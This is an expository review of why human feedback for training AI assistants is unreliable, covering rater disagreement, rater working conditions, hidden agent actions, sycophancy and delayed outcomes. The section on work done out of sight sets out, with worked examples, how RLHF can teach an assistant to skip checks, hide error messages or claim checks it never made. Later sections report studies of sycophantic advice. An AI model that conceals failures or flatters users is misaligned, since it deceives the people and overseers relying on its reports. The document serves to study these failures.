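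As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each will give the same answer every time, so repeating the question does not reveal the difference. Researchers can find such differences by interviewing raters or by using differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method that checks whether groups with similar views on other items answer one item differently. Clearer instructions can fix differences in interpretation but not in values, so developers must decide whose values count when raters' values differ.

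*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI's guide for contractors who judge replies to real ChatGPT conversations. It says an excellent reply understands what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Two raters who weigh accuracy and warmth differently could both follow the guide and still disagree. Contractors must summarise the user's request before they rate the replies, so a reviewer could at least see when two of them have understood it differently.

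Whether a dissenting rating counts as an error also depends on what developers want from raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of the raters' role in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. On the extension account, raters apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to judge. On the evidence account, raters supply information the developers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority account, a representative group of raters has the standing to decide, much as a legislature does, and developers should follow its decision even if they disagree.

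| Role of raters | What a dissenting rating means | How to combine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | An error, if the developers disagree with it | One label, which developers can overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | An error by at least one rater | Usually a majority vote among qualified raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | Part of what the developers want to measure | The share of raters who gave each answer |
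| Authority | A legitimate vote, even if it loses | A fair rule, which may protect minorities |

InstructGPT mostly fits the extension account. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they favoured job applicants who agreed with their own rankings. Anthropic's early RLHF work is closer to the evidence account, since the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne's example of the authority account is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and lets developers choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

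Problems arise when a project mixes these roles without noticing. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not say whether to judge by company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions like these may partly explain why agreement among raters is often low. Similarly, if a company recruited a varied group to find out what people consider offensive, then dropped the raters who disagreed with its staff, it would discard the information it was trying to collect.

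Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements separately for each quality. Qualified raters should check medical dosages, while a representative sample should judge what is offensive. Developers can mostly follow their own taste on tone, but should let the public decide whether a model takes sides in political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict, as when the warmest answer is also the least accurate. But the problem arises with every method, Coyne notes, since any single reward score already weights the qualities somehow. In the renter's case, inspectors could establish whether the canal flat is damp, but raters could not determine by vote how much a dry flat is worth to the renter.

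### Giving reliable raters more weight

Software can estimate which raters err most without knowing the right answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The software guesses the better answer in each pair, then calculates how often each rater chose that answer, chose the other or called a tie. It uses these rates to improve its guesses, then repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

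Suppose ties are impossible and both answers are equally likely to be better at the outset. Two raters who are right 60% of the time choose answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses answer B. The odds that A is better are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

This gives B an 80% chance of being better, so one reliable rater outvotes two unreliable ones.

RGPO drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, an evenly split pair still has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair.

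Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three training methods, two small language models and two datasets. It raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and slightly lowered the other four. In one test with Direct Preference Optimization, a Llama model's length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. But AI judges decide the winners on both benchmarks, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the new models.

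Most of the improvement in that test depended on estimating raters' reliability. When the researchers counted all raters equally but still gave more weight to pairs the raters agreed on, the win rate was 35.8%, barely better than ordinary training. But the estimates also led RGPO to discard more pairs. In the MultiPref dataset, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing contested pairs. Removing the pairs raters felt least confident about produced a win rate of only 36.1%, so the choice of which pairs to remove seems to matter.

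The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all first-position ratings as one person's, all second-position ratings as another's, and so on. Most scores still improved, which the researchers take as a sign that the positions reflect real differences in how people rated. It could also mean that RGPO can produce some of its gains without much information about individual raters.

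The main risk is to raters with minority preferences. RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, although Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical summary rather than the only correct answer. In practice, raters are scored as reliable when they agree with the other raters. This makes sense when they are judging facts. But suppose eight of ten raters like blunt advice and two like gentle advice. The two will often be outvoted, so the software will score them as less reliable and give less weight to all their judgments, including those about whether the advice is accurate. In the two-option example, if a rater chose the majority's answer less than half the time, the calculation would even count that rater's vote for an answer as evidence against it.

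RGPO's benchmarks would not detect this loss. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean ignoring minority preferences that ought to count, and blames it partly on methods that treat outlying ratings as noise. Developers could reduce the risk by estimating raters' reliability only from questions with known answers. They would also need enough ratings from each person, since Huang and colleagues found that most raters with very low scores in MultiPref had judged few pairs.

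### Working conditions

Some contradictions come from raters' working conditions. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on people who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the investigation. One rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Another rater said the guidelines changed too quickly for people to apply them consistently. When guidelines change, a rater who follows every instruction can still contradict their own earlier ratings.

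When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and settle on an answer. One rater told Bansal that the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". Meetings like this can raise agreement rates without making the ratings more accurate. They also hide disagreements that might have revealed a badly worded question.

Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers, so their accounts do not show how common these problems are. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, poor ratings would distort Google's tests more than its training.

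Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their work on OpenAI's models. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, one of whom admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it removes anyone it catches doing this. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but that is too vague to show how many ratings were affected.

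When a rater relies on AI, developers unknowingly collect an AI's judgement instead of a human's. If many raters use the same model, they will share its errors and may agree with each other more often. To detect AI use, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. If the rater only chooses between two answers, speed is the only one of these signs they can check, because the rater hasn't written anything.

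Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices only dilute the data, but a rater who always picks the worse of two answers cancels out about one and a half ordinary raters, if those err one time in six. Giving raters the same item more than once would expose random choices, but it would miss someone who always picks the worse answer, because that person is consistent. Comparing raters with one another would catch that person, but it could also flag an honest rater with unusual values.

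## What raters cannot see when they judge

A careful, consistent rater can still prefer the worse answer because something relevant is out of view. The hired rater who reads the renter's transcript lacks four things that somebody else knows or could find out that day:

- The renter's purpose and circumstances. The renter may have asthma, or may plan to leave after three months, without having typed either.
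- The facts needed to check a claim. If the assistant gives a legal limit on deposits, the rater may not know whether the figure is right.
- The steps the assistant took. If its search for complaints about the landlord failed, the rater may see only advice that mentions no complaints.
- Time. Checking the rents, train times and tenancy law could take an hour, and the rater has a few minutes.

The rater doesn't know how the tenancy will turn out either, but on that day nobody does.

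### The same answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a user's circumstances affect an answer's safety rating. Three leading models of the time answered common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients, the most vulnerable of whom had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

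The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a client profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For clients with few problems, the score stayed the same or rose slightly. A judge without context seems to rate answers as if the client were average, so it mainly misjudges advice to the people whom bad advice would hurt most.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and a profile full of risks may itself make a judge more likely to find danger. They trust the direction of the effect more than its size, since the drop appeared with all three models and on both subjects.

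### Judging by tone

Raters who cannot check an answer's claims still have to judge it, and they can easily see its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, then asked hired raters to mark which outputs contained errors. The researchers also checked a sample of outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

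| Instruction on tone | Outputs in which raters saw a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the more assertive outputs, while the raters found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so their three figures are rough, but chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The cautious outputs may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

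The raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both outputs for seven kinds of error.

First impressions also affected the ratings. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some outputs written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. When other raters gave a single overall quality score, factual errors lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did.

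Those models are now old, but people still respond to signs of confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct.

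On a five-point scale of accuracy, these participants gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The averages were also 3.77 for answers marked as high-confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. The confidence labels carried no information, but they affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust in wrong answers fell by about 1.4 points, trust in right answers rose by about 0.5, and the kind of label no longer made a difference. So participants cared about accuracy, but most had been unable to tell whether the answer was right. They had looked at one screenshot and had not been told to check it, so they were more like users who press a thumbs-up button than hired fact-checkers.

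### Work that happens out of sight

An assistant that searches the web or runs programs does much of its work where raters cannot see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. In their model, the true value of everything the assistant did, s, is G(s). The rater sees only an observation o, such as the final report, and holds a belief B(s | o) about what probably happened. The value that the rater perceives is the average over those possibilities:

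apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Raters compare observations by their apparent value, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. If developers train a reward model as though the raters had seen everything, the reward model learns the apparent value, and the assistant learns to maximise it.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained assistant with the best possible one. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the trained assistant's results by more than they would overestimate the best assistant's, and the trained assistant looks better to them. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the trained assistant's results by less than they would underestimate the best assistant's, but the trained assistant's true value is lower. Typically, it has spent effort on making good work visible.

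They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF prefers an inferior assistant to the best one, provided that events fully determine what the rater sees. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The inferior assistant appears more valuable than the best one but is actually less valuable. This is possible only if raters overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best assistant's.

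One of their software examples can be adapted to the renter. Suppose the assistant can check the landlord's record before giving advice, and the check works half the time. A successful check raises the renter's payoff by 5 units, and a failed check lowers it by 1. The assistant mentions the check only if it fails, so silence could mean that the check succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also attach a full log, but reading it after a successful check lowers the renter's payoff by 1 unit. When no check is mentioned, a trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance that one succeeded, and a suspicious rater thinks there is a 10% chance.

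| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value to the trusting rater | Apparent value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, mentions only failures | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Checks, attaches a full log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the check | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater values silence at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 units. Making the check produces silence only half the time and an error message otherwise, so the rater values it at 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.75. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to skip the check, which is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, RLHF teaches the assistant to attach the log, although the renter would be better off without it, which is overjustification. The two definitions overlap, because skipping the check for the trusting rater meets both, even though the assistant doesn't justify anything.

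In another example, an assistant can hide the error message if a software installation fails. Suppose that the installation works half the time and that a hidden failure is one unit worse than an open one. If a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, hiding errors looks worth 4.5 units but is really worth 3. Reporting them is worth 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF would stop favouring concealment only if the rater were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. But when an installation will probably fail and the assistant should leave it alone, a very suspicious rater marks down the resulting empty log, and RLHF teaches the assistant to try the installation anyway.

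Developers could in theory correct for what raters miss. Lang and colleagues show that comparisons determine the true value of every course of action, up to a constant, under these assumptions:

- Raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to apparent values.
- Developers know exactly what a rater would believe after each possible observation.
- There are enough comparisons to reveal the probability of every choice.
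- Every change to the true rewards would alter the apparent value of at least one observation.

The example behind the landlord check meets the last condition, but the hidden-errors example does not. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so feedback reveals only an average of the two values. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never learned the best action. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

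The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because nobody has a list of what a rater would believe after every possible report, and beliefs differ from person to person. If the last condition holds, small errors in estimating a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. The theory also leaves out assistants that directly influence what raters see. The renter's assistant writes its own report, so it could claim to have made the check when it hadn't.

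### Whether a value means the same thing everywhere

A rater who saw every step could still apply the wrong standard. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) argues that what a value requires depends on the situation, including the person, the AI system and their surroundings. The paper draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how social position shapes knowledge. In its account, people interpret the same value differently and rank it differently against other values, and the actions that serve it vary by setting. For example, fairness to the worst-off may require a bank to make fewer loans that borrowers cannot repay, and a hospital to miss fewer diagnoses.

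In Arzberger and colleagues' main example, a rater under acute stress judges two replies to a request for advice on stress and chooses the sympathetic one over the practical one. Nobody records the rater's mood, so training treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy. One stressed rater would add only random error, however. The model would be skewed as they describe only if many raters' judgments shifted in the same direction.

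More context would solve some of these problems but not all of them:

| What varies | In the renter's case | Would written context be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The action that serves a value | A healthy home has to be a dry one if the renter has asthma | Usually, once the rater knows about the asthma |
| The meaning of a value | "Affordable" could mean a low rent or a low total cost | Only if the renter has explained the word |
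| The ranking of values | Dry walls against £150 a month | Rarely, because the renter has to weigh them |

Some judgements depend on a group's own standard, so they need a rater from that group. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which people from different social groups interpret differently. Describing a group's view to an outside rater may help them predict the group's verdict, but its members can give that verdict themselves.

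The paper contains no experiment, and it defines a situation so broadly that almost anything about a person can matter, which is more than any form could record. Arzberger and colleagues reply that situations have much in common and that a few factors, such as culture and location, often identify people with shared values. They also argue that values take shape in the situation, so the renter may not know how much dry walls matter to them until they face the choice. They therefore want developers to collect judgements, reasons and circumstances from people as they use a system, as well as from hired raters beforehand.

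### Asking the user or telling the rater more

A renter who rates the advice knows their own purpose, budget and health, but may know no more about tenancy law than a hired rater and sees no more of the assistant's hidden work. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users could press thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the model had read. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. A user's rating is therefore better evidence that advice suits the user than that its claims are true.

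Developers can also give hired raters more context. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to the question, so that the models could use them too. For highly vulnerable clients, the safety score from a judge with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4. But five facts leave out a lot, and a judge without the profile still scored the answers about one point higher. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would share. The two lists largely matched, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts in common on health questions, so users seem to know which facts matter.

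*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) describes a way to add context when the user gives none. Software generates follow-up questions and answers for a vague query such as "Is coffee good for you?", and evaluators judge the response in light of them. All evaluators then have the same situation in mind, but it is invented and may not match the user's.

### Evidence and AI assistance

Raters cannot determine from context alone whether a claim is true. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google DeepMind of ways to help them judge accuracy. Hired raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, spending just under two and a half minutes on each. With access to web search, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%.

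People still did better than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters ten forms of AI assistance on the hard sentences. When the raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the AI's verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same, the raters must have been right on about 85% of the hard ones.

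That benefit faded as raters gained experience. Evidence alone stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Developers would need to keep testing whether an aid still helps the people who use it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found similar problems when AI suggests answers. Participants worked on the questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was least confident. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the 37.7% that the model achieved alone. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They had mostly adopted correct suggestions and had learned little about spotting wrong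 ones.

AI-written critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in other models' outputs. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

AI assistance can improve human review even when reviewers accept some of the AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers the checking of requests for court rulings against people who never responded to a claim. Reviewers accepted some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. On most of the legal requirements, reviewers did worse than the AI without its help and better than the AI with it.

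Even when AI assistance raises raters' average accuracy, it can add shared bias, because raters who read the same wrong critique may all repeat its mistake. Developers therefore have reason to keep some unassisted judgements for comparison.

None of these aids shows a rater what an agent did out of sight. Developers could provide the full record, but raters also lack the time to read it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few time-consuming reviews of the whole record with many quick judgements of the visible part, or letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning the model works only if it answers truthfully.

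Breaking the problem into smaller parts has not solved this either. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on a test of factual search, but did not improve it on three tests of detecting deception. They suspect that the subtasks covered the conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

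## Ratings given before the outcome is known

If a user asks an AI system which of two flats to rent, a rater who has the full transcript, an hour to check it and a surveyor's report on both flats would still have to guess how the tenancy will turn out. A rating given that day therefore combines an opinion of the conversation with a forecast of what will follow, and a reward model trained on such ratings learns to predict the two together.

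### What a judgement of an unfinished episode expresses

Suppose that raters compare pieces of advice one month after the renters acted on them. Their choices could express any of three quantities:

- Partial return: the results so far.
- Bootstrapped return: the results so far plus the results the rater expects.
- Regret: how far the choice fell short of the best one available. In this technical sense, regret is a calculated shortfall and not a feeling.

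In the table below, the first renter has saved some money by renting the canal flat, and the damp has not appeared yet. The second renter, with a poor credit record, could get nothing better than a basement flat.

| Advice | Results so far | Results to come | Total | Best total available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal flat, first renter | 2 | −6 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill flat, first renter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
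| Basement flat, second renter | −1 | −5 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

With b at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater who looks only at the results so far will prefer the canal flat to the hill flat 88% of the time. A rater who also counts future results will prefer the hill flat 99% of the time. A rater who adds up all the results will prefer the canal flat to the basement 88% of the time, because the canal flat's total is −4 and the basement's is −6. A rater who judges by regret will prefer the basement 99% of the time, because the renter who took the basement got the best flat on offer and the renter who took the canal flat did not.

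These figures apply when the rater's forecast is accurate. A rater who doesn't know about the damp might expect the canal flat to bring another 3 units. This rater would put its total at 5 and choose it over the hill flat 98% of the time.

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and Atari games counts only the results so far. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people do not judge this way. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has been damaged, but most people would say it did better. In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), two routes both have a partial return of −2, because each takes two steps and loses one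 point per step. The route towards the goal has no regret, while the route away from it has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs along the way. The players made 1,812 comparisons of short routes, and the researchers calculated how well each formula predicted their choices. The regret formula typically gave the chosen route a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Neither formula predicts people's choices well, but both the points a route scored and where it started and ended clearly influenced them. Unlike people who rate advice, the players knew the rules and could see the whole map.

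Nothing in the game depended on chance, so the test cannot show how people treat luck. Partial return and regret differ sharply when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. It is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision. If the prize falls to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and refusing it is the right decision. A perfectly consistent rater who judges by results ranks a win above refusing and refusing above a loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so a learner cannot tell from these rankings whether to gamble. A rater who judges by regret favours the right decision even when it loses, but must know which decision was right. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when the rater has little expertise.

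### Goals mixed with forecasts

A rater's forecast can be wrong even when their goals are perfectly clear. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore give the forecast its own term:

score of an episode = sum of the rewards so far + V(situation at the end)

V is the value the rater expects from then on, whether or not the expectation is correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula and calls the two parts realised and anticipated rewards. In chess, a rater who cares only about winning will often choose the sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen. A learner that leaves out V infers that the rater values capturing queens. Similarly, if raters choose confident advice because they expect it to work, a reward model may reward confidence itself.

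Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, a learner that estimates both terms can recover the rater's goals from choices based on mistaken forecasts. In a simulation, two artificial raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. The raters made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when the two routes in each comparison ended on the same square, because the forecasts were then equal and cancelled out.

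Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers do not allow this separation, because each answer comes with its own forecast and the rater's choice reflects only the sum of the two terms. The forecasts would cancel if both answers led to the same situation, but the canal flat and the hill flat lead to different ones. The forecasts would also disappear if the rater waited until all the consequences were known.

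### Thumbs up and later regret on Claude.ai

Some users do come back and say what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They used AI classifiers to flag conversations with the potential for three kinds of harm:

- In reality distortion, the user could come to believe something false, for example because the assistant confirms that neighbours are spying on them.
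- In value judgement distortion, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable.
- In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision or act, for example by asking for a break-up message to send word for word.

Severe potential for each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was more common when people sought personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind.

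The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so differences in how generously people rate conversations about, for example, relationships and code do not fully explain it.

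When the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings differed by type of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average among users who had apparently acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people with false beliefs do not know that anything has gone wrong, while the signs of the other two harms often include regret. The low ratings are therefore partly a result of how the cases were identified, since a search for people who express regret will find people who are unhappy with the advice.

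These cases show that a rating given on the day can miss later harm. In about 50 conversations, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, and many later regretted it. Some were blocked or rejected, or made a family conflict worse. The researchers' summary gives "I should have listened to my own intuition" as a typical remark. In about 50 other conversations, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still believed the theory.

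This evidence has several limits:

- Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked.
- Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant. They may have liked the warmth of these conversations and not the part that could mislead them.
- Potential for harm is not harm. Someone who regularly asks "what should I do" may get good answers and have every reason to be pleased.
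- Users who regret following advice may never return to say so. Signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and Sharma and colleagues treat this as a minimum.

Some ratings become outdated because users never return to change them. If a renter gives an AI's advice about a flat a thumbs up in March and discovers damp there in November, the thumbs up stays in the data, and a developer may use it for training.

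### Asking people again after days or weeks

Experiments can follow up with people who would otherwise drop out of contact. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

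By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, where the model also made suggestions, the figure was 59.5%. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. People would therefore often act on advice whose consequences had been forecast wrongly.

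Following the advice did not leave people measurably better off than talking about hobbies, as the control group did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, and at the follow-up the two groups did not differ. Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received this personalized advice felt slightly better at the follow-up than those who received impersonal advice, but no better than the control group.

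The follow-up also shows that a later rating can mislead without a control group. When asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who had followed advice about their problems scored it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was just as large among people who had followed suggestions about hobbies, so it does not show that the advice about problems worked. Following any suggestion may do people good, or people who follow suggestions may be more motivated to change, or they may give the answer they think researchers want.

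Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. They studied one conversation with one model, and a filter removed the model's harmful replies. Well-being is also only part of true utility. For example, advice to take the hill flat could save the renter a thousand pounds without changing their mood three weeks later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared styles of AI advice in five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their sycophantic AI affirmed whatever the user thought, and their neutral AI offered several perspectives without taking sides. The longest study divided 1,364 people among the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, and no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal questions with it every other day for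 three weeks.

| | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| After each conversation | Users felt more understood, found it more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice |
| Over three weeks: satisfaction with real-life social contact | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Over three weeks: time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Over three weeks: feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
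| Over three weeks: willingness to accept that one may be wrong | No clear difference |

Users gave higher ratings after each session to the AI that left people less satisfied with their social lives. The drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The ratings also measure something different from social satisfaction, since a user can correctly judge that a conversation was pleasant and helpful but have no way of noticing that it has made talking to friends seem like more effort by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether the advice turned out well.

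The sycophantic AI's advantage depended on what participants were asked. In a one-off study, 391 people rated it higher than the neutral AI for emotional support, for recognising their strengths and for making them feel certain, but rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. A single thumbs-up rating would have hidden these differences. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

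### Why later judgement can also mislead

Developers should not simply trust what people say later, because using a system changes how they judge it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Some versions of the AI used personal information about the participants and one did not. Participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness, competence and closeness to them depended more on how long they had been using it than on whether it used their personal information, so a rating on day five partly measures familiarity.

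Experience can also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

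Participants' initial choice of partner still affected how they rated the conversation. People who had asked for an AI and got one rated it above human partners on all four measures, including empathy and enjoyment. Those who had wanted a person mostly rated the AI no better than a human partner. An AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies were to the two groups, so the ratings seem to reflect what people had wanted as well as what they got.

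In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would discuss them with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, though people could choose both. Willingness to turn to an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to.

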